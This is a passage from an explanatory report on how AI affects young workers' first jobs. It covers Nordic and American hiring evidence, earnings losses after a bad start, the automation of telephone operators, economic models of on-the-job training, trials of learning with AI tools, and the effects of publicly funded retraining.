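Strict dismissal rules may even make things worse for beginners. An employer that cannot easily dismiss a new recruit has reason to delay hiring if AI might be able to do the job in two years. Klein Teeselink and Carey's analysis of 39 countries, as reported by Hernæs and Kostøl, gives this some support. It found that AI exposure reduced job adverts more in countries with stricter protection. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the rules may not be the cause.

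Sweden's last-in-first-out rule could produce a gap between young and old without AI, since any round of redundancies tends to hit the newest staff. But Lodefalk and colleagues found that the change in separations among young workers was only about a quarter as large as the change in hiring. Redundancies under the rule can therefore explain only a small part of the decline. (Outdated occupation codes may also have made the fall in hiring look larger than it was.)

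It is harder to test whether young people's greater reliance on temporary contracts matters. The main Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian estimates do not separate temporary from permanent jobs, and the French figures cover only permanent ones. A French employer that switched to hiring beginners on temporary contracts would appear in these figures to have stopped hiring them.

The Norwegian result is more informative because collective agreements there set minimum pay by sector, so employers cannot easily respond to weaker demand for beginners by paying them less. Any effect of AI should therefore show up mainly in the number of jobs, but for most of the period no such effect appeared.

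### The business cycle

Interest rates cannot easily explain why Norway and Sweden differ. Norway's central bank raised its rate from zero in September 2021 to 4.5% by January 2024. Sweden's went from zero in April 2022 to 4% in September 2023.

Higher interest rates may still explain much of the fall in Swedish job adverts. Sweden's central bank began raising rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Lodefalk and colleagues could estimate a separate change after each event. They used 4.6 million adverts and two measures of AI exposure. The table shows how much the number of adverts for the most exposed occupations changed relative to others.

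| Exposure measure | After the first rate rise | Further change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish researchers' own index | –12% | –6% (not significant) |
| Eloundou and colleagues' scores | –2% (not significant) | –9% |

The timing suggests that interest rates were responsible when the researchers use their own index, but that ChatGPT was responsible when they use the scores that the American, Finnish and Norwegian studies use. Neither result holds when the researchers allow exposed occupations to have their own trend, so this test does not show which was responsible.

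Earlier American downturns show that employment can fall more for young workers than for older ones without AI being the cause. Meng and Chen found that young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% between 2022 and the end of 2025, relative to both other industries and older workers. This was close to the falls of 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession. In both earlier periods, though, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while this time their employment did not fall.

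### Adoption, end dates and young people's choices

The declines in young hiring are not clearest in the countries where AI use is highest. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and well ahead of the other Nordic countries, according to Norwegian SciTech News. The EU average was 15%. In a Finnish survey, the share of employed people using it at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025.

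But the number of users is a crude measure, because it counts a nurse who asks a chatbot to polish an email the same as an insurer that uses AI for all its claims letters. Hernæs and Kostøl cite interviews from 2024 in which Norwegian professionals said they mostly used AI to experiment and to complement their own work. If employers in Norway began to automate tasks later than American firms, one would expect a gap to open in 2025.

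Different end dates can explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The data in the Danish study and in Facius and Iacono's Norwegian study end before the Norwegian gap appears, so they provide little evidence about 2025 and 2026. End dates do not explain the contrast between Finland and Sweden, because the Finnish data run three months longer and still show no decline.

The mix of jobs does not explain the difference between Sweden and Finland either. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish sample to match Finland's industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's measure of AI exposure, and the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that vocational training may steer young Finns towards less exposed first jobs, but they have not tested this.

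Young people's choices may also differ between countries. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite Goller and colleagues, who studied the Swiss apprenticeship market. After ChatGPT's release, young people searched much less for apprenticeships in occupations that demand strong language and reasoning skills. The number of signed contracts did not fall immediately, but the quality of applicants for roles highly exposed to AI fell. If enough young people avoid an occupation because they expect AI to take it over, their employment there will fall even if employers want as many beginners as before.

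## What happens to young people who miss the usual first job?

Young people who start work in a recession typically earn about 10% less in their first year than they otherwise would have, and the gap takes about ten years to close. Economists call this lasting loss scarring. Unlike a recession, automation usually eliminates jobs permanently. The closest historical case is telephone operating in the United States, a common first job for young women until AT&T, the country's main telephone company, replaced most operators with machines. Operators did badly in cities where telephone service was automated, but the young women who came after them found other work.

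### Measuring the cost of a bad start

People who fail to find a good first job may differ from those who succeed, so a direct comparison would mix up the effects of a bad start with those of other disadvantages. Most researchers instead use difference-in-differences to compare whole groups, such as people who started work in a state where unemployment had just risen and people who started in one where it had not.

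In *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (2020), von Wachter sets out the usual regression, which in simplified form is

log earnings = γₑ + βₑ × U + state effect + year effect

U is the unemployment rate in the state and year in which a person started work, and e is the number of years since then. γₑ is the normal rise in earnings with experience. βₑ is the change in earnings, e years into a career, for each extra percentage point of unemployment at the start. A group has caught up when βₑ reaches zero.

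Students can distort the comparison by delaying graduation or moving to a state with more jobs. To account for delays, *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college* (Kahn, 2010) used people's year of birth to predict when they would graduate. *Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2018) also accounted for moving. It assigned each group the unemployment rate its members would have faced if they had moved and studied in the usual proportions. If a fifth of Californians typically lived in Nevada by age 18, Nevada's rate would make up a fifth of the average used for Californians. This adjustment made little difference to the results.

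These estimates are averages that include people who got the job they wanted. If a third of a graduating class misses out and the rest lose nothing, an average loss of 10% means a loss of 30% for that third.

### The first loss and how fast it fades

Kahn studied white American men who graduated from college around the deep recession of the early 1980s. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) links Canadian university records to data on graduates' later employers. *Cashier or Consultant* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2014) covers American graduates from 1974 to 2011. Schwandt and von Wachter studied Americans of all education levels who started work between 1976 and 2015.

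| Study | First loss per point of unemployment | Later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | 6–7% of wages | 2.5% per point after 15 years |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | About 2% of earnings | Fades over about ten years |
| Altonji and colleagues | About 2.5% of earnings | Averages 1.8% a year over ten years in a large recession |
| Schwandt and von Wachter | Nearly 4% of earnings | Just under 1% per point after ten years |

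Kahn's figures, as The American Prospect reports them, are much higher than the others. They come from a single survey and one severe recession, so the larger studies are more reliable. Schwandt and von Wachter found larger losses than the Canadian ones, probably because their data include people without degrees, who lose more.

Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that when a recession raises unemployment by three percentage points, young people entering the job market initially lose about 11% of their earnings. The loss shrinks to 2.6% after ten years, and adds up to about 60% of one year's average earnings over time. These figures probably understate the losses because they exclude people with no earnings.

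Most of the lasting loss comes from lower hourly pay. The effect on employment generally disappears within four or five years, according to von Wachter. Each percentage point of unemployment costs new workers roughly twice as much as it costs workers in general.

Von Wachter also describes a study he did with Bender of German apprentices, which is closer to the case of missing one particular job. They estimated the effect of having to leave the training firm from year-to-year changes in how many apprentices each firm kept on. Those who had to leave earned substantially less at first, but the effect faded after about five years. That is half the usual time after a recession, perhaps because other employers were still hiring normally.

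### Who catches up

Workers normally make much of their career progress early. Americans have about seven employers in their first ten years of work, and their earnings roughly double. In a recession, graduates tend to start at smaller firms that pay less. Canadian graduates who started in a recession then changed jobs more often than usual and reached better employers over about five years. After that, their pay kept recovering while they stayed with the same firm.

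Graduates whose university, subject and degree predicted high earnings moved to better firms quickly and had only short-term losses. Those with the lowest predicted earnings could lose pay permanently. In the United States, the loss for high-school graduates is about double that for college graduates and lasts longer. Moving to another region helps college graduates recover, but does not help people with less education. Non-white entrants lose more than white ones, mainly because they work fewer weeks in the first four years.

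Some occupations are hard to enter later. Von Wachter cites Oyer's studies of Stanford business graduates and new economics PhDs. Among those who finished in a downturn, the business graduates were much less likely to go into investment banking, and the economists were less likely to get academic jobs. Both effects were permanent. In Japan, where most graduates get regular jobs through career fairs at the end of university, those who don't get one cannot return to the fairs and often spend years in unstable or part-time work.

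Unemployment insurance seldom helps, because new entrants have usually worked too little to qualify.

### What fast and slow recovery cost

Suppose a graduate would normally earn $40,000 in the first year of a 40-year career, with pay rising by $4,000 a year to $80,000 in year 11 and then staying level. A bad start cuts the first year's pay by 10%, or $4,000. The lifetime cost depends mostly on how the graduate's pay changes after that.

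| Recovery | Path of the loss | Total lost | Share of career earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Shrinks by 2 points a year and is gone in year 6 | $13,600 | 0.5% |
| Slow | Shrinks by 1 point a year and is gone in year 11 | $28,600 | 1.0% |
| Incomplete | Shrinks by 1 point a year to 3%, then stays there | $102,800 | 3.5% |

The slow path is close to Schwandt and von Wachter's average for a three-point rise in unemployment, while the best-placed Canadian graduates were nearer the fast path. The 3% gap in the last row is invented, but it shows why it matters that some graduates never fully recover. Although the gap is too small to notice in one year's pay, it costs them more than three times as much as a slow but complete recovery. With future pay discounted at 3% a year, the incomplete recovery still costs about $64,000, compared with $26,000 for the slow one.

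Losses may return even after a recovery at ten years. Kahn found that losses among people who graduated in the early 1980s grew again after about 15 years, and Schwandt and von Wachter later found the same among entrants of all education levels. From their late thirties, these groups also died at higher rates than people who started work in better times, from causes including heart disease, liver disease and drug overdoses. These findings are less certain than those for the first ten years because few recession cohorts are old enough to study in this way.

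### How AT&T automated its operators

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that up to 15% of women in this group born around 1900 may have been operators at some point, because as many as 40% of operators left each year. The work required good eyesight, clear speech and quick arithmetic, and paid better than most alternatives. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

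The number of possible connections grew with the network, and manual switching became slow and expensive. AT&T began installing dial telephones and mechanical switches around 1920. Engineers could convert a small city in a few minutes, and callers then connected their own local calls.

Similar cities switched to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such differences to compare 261 cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not, all with at most 100,000 people. They adjusted for city size, the main reason for switching. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. This removed almost 2% of all the jobs held by young women in this group.

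### The women already working as operators

Following these women was difficult because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators from converted cities were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

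Feigenbaum and Gross's conclusion that older operators suffered most holds for employment but not for pay. Among women still working ten years later, those who had been 16 to 20 were in occupations that paid about 6% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in, compared with about 4% less for those who had been over 25.

### The women who came later

The share of young women in work hardly changed among those who reached working age after their city converted. They were also no more likely to stay at school or marry. The table shows how the jobs of young working women changed after conversion.

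| | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators (percentage points) | –1.9 | –1.2 |
| Typists and secretaries (percentage points) | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Restaurant workers (percentage points) | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Typical pay of the occupations they worked in | –1.9% | –0.2% |

Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Teenagers were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less. The 1.9% fall in typical pay is an average over all working women aged 16 to 20, and only about 2% of them would have been operators. If the others' jobs did not change, the women who would have been operators must have lost far more than 1.9%.

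The finding that employment held up is also imprecise. The best estimate is no change, but the margin of error includes a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of lower wages either, though they cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

They attribute the stability mainly to new demand for the same kind of worker. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. But where the Great Depression was most severe and other employers had less money to hire, young women's employment did fall after automation.

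### How far these cases apply to AI

After a recession, young people recover largely by moving to better employers once hiring picks up. If AI takes over junior tasks permanently, a stronger economy may not bring those jobs back, and people who keep waiting for one could lose more than the recession estimates imply. But a recession hits most employers at once, while AI has little effect on many occupations. Someone who moves early into an occupation where employers are still hiring might recover faster, as the German apprentices did.

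The telephone operators' case is closer to AI's because the jobs did not return, but it involved a single occupation. Conversion to mechanical switching removed about 2 of every 100 jobs young women held in a city. If AI caused all of the recent American gap, it has already removed 5 to 9 exposed jobs for every 100 young workers in the payroll sample. Mechanical switches could not do secretarial work, so women who would have been operators could still become secretaries. AI can do much of the work of both secretaries and customer service workers, the modern counterparts of operators. Restaurant jobs are still available, but they were the worse-paid alternative.

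Feigenbaum and Gross are more optimistic. They argue that most automation today will happen more slowly than a switch to dial, so young people will have time to choose other training. This is a fair point about any one city, where the jobs disappeared almost overnight, but the change was slow across the country. AT&T had dials on 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. An AI model becomes available everywhere on the same day, although employers take longer to reorganise work around it.

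The Depression result is another reason for caution, because American employers in general are hiring little now. Later cohorts of young women did well when other employers could hire them, and employers are less able to take on new workers now than in much of the 1920s.

### Students are leaving computer science

Many students are already avoiding computer science, one of the fields most exposed to AI. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. Palmer and Knott report in *Preliminary Enrollment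 Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026) that undergraduate enrolment across all subjects was still growing, though more slowly than before.

A fall of 12% in one year is steep because most students are partway through a degree. A four-year programme with 100 students in each year, none of whom leave early, would have to cut its intake from 100 to 52 to shrink by 12%. So some existing students have probably switched subject or dropped out.

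AI is unlikely to be the only reason, especially for graduate students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also points to the cost of study and new limits on federal loans to graduate students. But students do have reason to worry about the job market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* cites New York Fed data in which computer science has one of the highest graduate unemployment rates of any subject, alongside anthropology and art history.

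Some students are staying close to computing. Data science and data analytics programmes had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 and were growing quickly, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*. Others may be choosing health care, where the Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026) shows rising enrolment.

Past students seem to have gained from adapting to a weak economy. Bičáková, Cortes and Mazza (*Make Your Own Luck*, 2021) studied nearly 40 cohorts of American graduates and found that those who started college when unemployment was high later earned more, especially women. Changing subject and moving to better-paid places explained up to a quarter of the gain. Choosing a subject with AI in mind is harder, since a student who starts in 2026 will typically graduate in 2030, when AI may be able to do quite different tasks.

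### Where graduates are working now

Most young American graduates still work in professional or managerial jobs. EPI found that 63% of those aged 22 to 27 worked in professional, management, business and financial occupations in the year to March 2026. Another 12.5% worked in services, 10% in office support and 8% in sales. The share in jobs that need no degree has risen only slightly over three years.

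These figures do not show a mass move of young people into restaurant and shop jobs, but they also do not track individuals. For example, a graduate who wanted to be a software developer and became a school administrator has missed out on a job exposed to AI but has still found professional work.

Earnings give a clearer sign of a bad start. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* reports an initial 13% fall in earnings for the graduates most exposed to AI, which is at least as large as the first loss in a typical recession. Even the first graduates to start work after ChatGPT's release have had less than four years to recover, which is too short to tell whether their earnings will recover slowly or never fully recover.

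## How will beginners become experts if AI does the routine work?

A young person who misses a first job in law or software also misses the training that comes with it. Employers need that training too, because they would normally promote the juniors of 2026 in the 2030s. If AI does the routine work, firms lose one of their main reasons to hire beginners, and those they do hire may get less of the practice they need to become experts.

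### Becker's training problem

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished between specific training, which is useful at only one firm (such as learning its own booking system), and general training, which is useful at many (such as learning to draft a contract). Firms have little reason to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the worker as soon as it is finished. Workers do have a reason, and they can pay for it by accepting a wage below the value of what they produce.

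Junior workers fund their training by doing routine work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. The fees cover the associate's salary and training.

Suppose a junior produces work worth $90,000 a year, earns $60,000 and takes up $30,000 of senior colleagues' time. The firm breaks even. If AI can do half of the junior's work at almost no cost, the junior adds only $45,000 and the firm loses $45,000 a year. To break even again, it would have to cut the salary to $15,000.

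### Garicano and Rayo's model of training

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, modelled this exchange between an expert and a novice. The novice has no savings, cannot make a binding promise to pay later, and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The most profitable arrangement for the expert has four steps:

1. The expert teaches the novice enough to do some useful work. This is free, because the novice has no money.
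2. The novice works and the expert keeps everything they produce. (Real juniors get a wage, but a low one.)
3. The expert teaches a little more at a time, always promising just enough future knowledge to make staying worthwhile.
4. Once the expert has taught everything, the novice is free to go and keeps what they earn from then on.

If the expert taught everything at once, the novice would leave without compensating the expert, so training lasts longer than learning requires. Fudenberg and Rayo (2017), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, add that novices also compensate the expert by working harder than is efficient, as junior bankers may do.

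A simplified version shows how long training lasts. Let F be what a fully trained person produces in a year, T the length of training in years, and r the rate at which both sides discount the future. A novice who leaves after t years produces x(t) a year from then on. One who stays gets nothing until year T, and F a year after that. The novice is just willing to stay if

x(t) = F × e^(−r(T − t))

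The novice's output therefore starts at F × e^(−rT) and grows at rate r, the same growth that Garicano and Rayo (2013) derived in an earlier version. Growth and discounting cancel out, so every year of training is worth the same to the expert at the outset, and the total is

T × F × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the expert more years of the novice's work, but the novice starts out less productive. The expert gains the most when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. The novice then starts at about 37% of full output (F/e, where e ≈ 2.718). Training lasts five years at a discount rate of 20% and ten years at 10%, so more patient people end up with longer apprenticeships.

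### The expertise leverage ratio

AI changes both ends of this arrangement. It raises the floor, because a novice who knows no more than AI does adds nothing. It may also raise the ceiling by making a fully trained person more productive. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, combine the two in what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

R = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

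(An earlier version divided by the output of AI working alone.) Garicano and Rayo found that if R is above e, training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. The expert would have started the novice at F/e anyway, which is above the floor, so training lasts as long as before.

If R is below e, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start to lift the novice above AI. That leaves less knowledge to exchange for the novice's work, and training shrinks to ln(R)/r years.

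The table applies the simplified version to an invented law firm with a discount rate of 20%. Money is in thousands of dollars.

| | Before AI | R = 4 | R = 2 | R = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of a trained lawyer | 300 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | – | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Novice's output at the start | 110 | 147 | 200 | 300 |
| Years of training | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
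| Total value to the firm, discounted | 552 | 736 | 693 | 432 |

With a ratio of 4, novices are worth more to the firm than before AI, but with a ratio of 1.33 they are worth less, and the firm stops hiring them if recruiting and supervising each one costs $500,000 in total. The danger in this model is the lack of hiring rather than poor training, because the few novices who still find a place elsewhere do well, finishing their training in about 17 months instead of five years.

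A ratio above e guarantees that training remains viable, but training can also remain viable at a lower ratio. In the R = 2 example, AI has made trained lawyers so much more productive that the firm still gains more from a novice than it used to.

These calculations count everything the novice produces as a gain to the firm. If the firm could get some of that work from AI without hiring anyone, a novice would add less, and even a ratio of 4 would be less reassuring.

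It is also hard to know which column a real firm is in. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a company track what a highly trained person produces with AI and what AI produces alone. But both figures change with each new model, and a firm deciding whether to hire a trainee needs to know what they will be in several years.

### Ide's model of who learns from whom

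Automation could also weaken training without reducing the number of entry-level jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people as novices for one period and experts for the next. Novices do routine work for an expert and pick up that expert's tacit knowledge. They become exactly as skilled as that expert, so their own expertise depends on whom they work for.

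A hypothetical city has 10 excellent lawyers, 20 average ones and 60 novices. Each practising lawyer needs four novices. The excellent lawyers take 40 of the novices, five average lawyers take the other 20, and the remaining average lawyers cannot find enough help to practise. Software then halves the number of novices each lawyer needs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices working for excellent lawyers | 40 | 20 |
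| Novices working for average lawyers | 20 | 40 |
| Lawyers in practice | 15 | 30 |

All 60 novices still have jobs and the city has twice as many lawyers in practice, so output rises at first. But only 20 novices become excellent lawyers, instead of 40. Excellent lawyers mentor the next generation, so with fewer of them the best methods spread more slowly and growth can fall.

Novices would pay to work for the best lawyers if they could, but in the model they have no savings and cannot borrow against what they will learn, so the most they can offer is to work for free. The best lawyers therefore have no reason to take on more novices than they need, even when the training would be worth more to the novices than it costs.

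The result depends on how much work each expert can handle. If the same software lets an excellent lawyer run two teams at once, the 10 excellent lawyers again need 40 novices, and no training places are lost. If each can run three teams, they could train all 60 novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits a loss of training places better than a growth in experts' practices, but acknowledges that data on where the displaced juniors go are scarce. Ide cites press reports of some graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

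Some of the model's assumptions probably overstate the effect. People learn from more than one mentor, and from books and mistakes. The basic model also treats all routine work as equally good training, although a junior learns much less from formatting slides than from sitting in on a negotiation. Ide relaxes this last assumption in an extension.

### Pay that comes later in a career

Both models rely on novices being unable to borrow. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can reduce an economy's long-run output even if everyone can borrow freely. When the automation saves firms little money, it lowers junior pay and raises senior pay by about the same amount. But people value pay less the longer they wait for it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $10,000 paid 20 years into a career is worth about $5,500 at the start. Some people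 therefore choose careers that need less experience, and the supply of seniors falls.

If automation saves enough money, the gain in productivity outweighs this loss. Asriyan and colleagues tested the mechanism on industrial robots in the United States. In industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce became older, and pay rose more steeply with age. This is evidence that the mechanism can operate, although robots affected different workers from AI.

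AI could also create new tasks that juniors can learn from. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn by doing the tasks that machines don't do, and skilled managers use the same technology to invent new tasks. When there is a lot to learn on the job, the economy can settle into either of two states. In the better one, cheaper AI helps managers create more junior work, which trains more managers, while in the worse one it removes junior work until nobody learns on the job. An early fall in junior hiring need not lead to the worse state, though the model does not show which one the United States is heading for.

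### Novices' output with AI

Experiments can show more directly whether people learn while they use AI. But many studies measure only how much people produce with it, and novices do well on that measure. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced a chatbot to suggest replies. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) reports that novices' productivity rose 34%, while experts gained little. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) also cites field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and less experienced developers gained more.

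Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group, that novice support agents trained faster with the chatbot and appeared to keep some of what they had learned after it was switched off. This is encouraging because the chatbot passed on the best agents' habits, which novices would otherwise have taken months to acquire. The agents also still had to deal with each customer themselves. Garicano expects that to be temporary, since customer support is one of the jobs that AI may soon do without a junior's help.

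### Programmers learning a new library

The results were worse for programmers who used AI to learn something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week. All had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. They completed two coding tasks, for which only half the engineers had an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without AI.

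The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less, though press reports often call this "17% lower". The gap was especially clear in questions on debugging, the skill a programmer most needs to check AI's code. The AI group was not significantly faster either.

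Within the AI group, participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, InfoQ (2026) reports. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. The comparison therefore does not prove that asking questions protects learning.

### Pupils and newer trials

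Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of an AI tutor with about a thousand high-school mathematics pupils. Pupils who used plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Pupils who used a second version, which gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and had no detectable loss in the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial and several newer ones.

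Fan also reports trials by Liu and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes, Barcaui, and Kumar and colleagues. The table shows how people in each trial did compared with those who had no AI, or in Kumar's trial, how much they improved.

| Trial | People | Help from AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | Coding assistant | 17 points lower on a quiz |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 pupils, in all groups | Answers | 17% lower in an exam |
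| Bastani and colleagues | As above | Hints | No detectable loss |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Assistant | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 | Feedback on practice conversations | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

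A loss of 0.42 standard deviations would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 34th, and a gain of 0.27 would move them to about the 61st.

In these results, people did better when they used AI to help with their own attempts than when they had it give them answers. In Liu's trials, the harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's, people who had the assistant explain things kept their gains after it was taken away, while those who had it write text lost theirs. Fan considers it likely that learning depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but notes that no trial has assigned this at random. Researchers can't control it directly, because people given a tutor that offers only hints may not think about them.

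Making AI less convenient may help a little. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which scores rose by 1.95 points among people without AI, 1.66 among those who found it inconvenient to use, and 1.32 among those who found it convenient. The difference between the first and last groups could easily be due to chance.

Records of everyday use are consistent with the less favourable trials. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that students spent less time on problems AI could solve after ChatGPT's release. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, which would be expected if some students were handing in AI's answers.

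None of this research follows juniors for the years it takes to become an expert. A same-day quiz shows what someone has learned so far, and an engineer who scores badly after an hour with Trio may know it well after six months. Small losses in learning may also add up when people use AI for every new task.

### Software engineers in South Korea

In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates. They found that seniors now use AI to do the minor bug fixes and routine coding they used to hand to juniors. Juniors therefore lose the chance to struggle with a problem and fail at it before someone explains the answer. Educational research that Yu and Moon cite suggests that this struggle improves understanding, though it slows people down at first.

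They also found that students felt unable to opt out of AI because so many of their classmates used it. A student who spends a weekend on an assignment that others finish in an hour may learn more but produce less. Seniors and juniors saw the situation differently, which made it harder for either group to correct.

The interviews describe a plausible way training could break down, but they cannot show how common it is, because Yu and Moon recruited the 14 people through their own contacts. The eight juniors had not yet started work in the industry, so their accounts of lost practice come from university. The evidence about workplaces comes from the six seniors.

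### Tutoring, simulation and harder work sooner

Optimists reply that beginners don't need to spend years on routine work. AI can tutor them, let them practise on simulated cases and help them with harder tasks from the start.

The evidence is strongest for practice with feedback. In Kumar's trial, people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved a great deal. This matters because people usually think of dealing with others as tacit knowledge that only experience can teach. Good tutoring still takes careful design. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. About 12% of beginners who got only questions to reflect on revised their work, compared with 27.5% of those who also got direct advice.

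Law schools have long used mock trials as simulated practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that simulation will have to replace much of what people used to pick up through paid work. But simulation does not solve Becker's problem. A firm that pays a junior $40 an hour to spend 500 hours on simulated cases spends $20,000 on work it can't bill to a client, and the junior can then take the skills to a rival.

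Harder work does bring in money, so it could solve both problems if juniors can do it. The junior in the earlier example earns $60,000 and now adds only $45,000. If an AI tutor cut the cost of training from $30,000 to $10,000 a year, the firm would still lose $25,000. For the firm to break even, the junior would have to produce that much more by taking on harder tasks with AI's help.

There is some sign of this among juniors who already have jobs. Garicano notes that Hosseini and Lichtinger also found more promotions of existing staff at firms that adopted AI. But those firms did not measurably add senior tasks to their adverts for junior jobs, so firms do not yet seem to be redesigning entry-level jobs around harder work.

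Rayo suggests that universities could instead train students to outperform AI before they are hired, by teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work. This would shift part of the training cost from firms to students or taxpayers. By the time students graduate, however, AI may have overtaken what they learned in their first year. Other ways to share the cost include subsidies, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for some years after they qualify.

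All of these proposals assume that employers will still need human experts. Asriyan and colleagues, for example, assume in their main model that automating senior work is too expensive. If AI does eventually take over that work, employers will suffer less from a shortage of experts, but young people who accepted years of low pay to become experts will not get the return they expected.

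## Does publicly funded retraining raise employment and earnings?

Publicly funded retraining raises employment and earnings by a few percentage points on average, but the gain usually takes a year or two to appear. Some of the largest American programmes had no measurable effect on earnings, and some participants gain by taking jobs that other job seekers would have got. Most of this evidence predates generative AI. It mainly covers factory workers, the long-term unemployed and disadvantaged young people, with less on graduates who cannot get a first office job.

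### Effects in the first year and later

Active labour market programmes are public help to find work, such as training, job-search assistance or a subsidy to an employer. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 evaluations of such programmes. The table gives the average effect on participants' employment, in percentage points, by time since the programme ended.

| Programme | Under 1 year | 1–2 years | Over 2 years |
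|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Job-search assistance | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Subsidised jobs at private firms | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
| All programmes | 1.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

A few very large estimates raise these averages. The median effect across all programmes was 1 percentage point in the first year, 3 in the second and 5 after that. For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree are about 10 percentage points more likely to have a job than those who stopped at high school.

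The columns also cover different sets of studies, which could create a false trend. Card and colleagues therefore looked at programmes with estimates for more than one period. The effect of a given training programme rose by about 3 points from the first year to the second and then levelled off. The effect of a given job subsidy did not rise, so the 21 points in the table probably reflect which subsidies researchers followed for longest.

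Training looks ineffective at first because people mostly stop looking for work while they study. Suppose two clerks lose their jobs on the same day. One starts looking at once and after four months finds a job that pays $3,000 a month. The other takes a six-month course, then looks for four months and finds a job that pays $3,300 a month. A year after losing their jobs, the first clerk has earned $24,000 and the second $6,600. The second now earns $300 a month more, but needs almost five more years to make up the difference. The course would therefore look like a failure in an evaluation that stopped after one year, but a success in one that compared only monthly pay in the second year.

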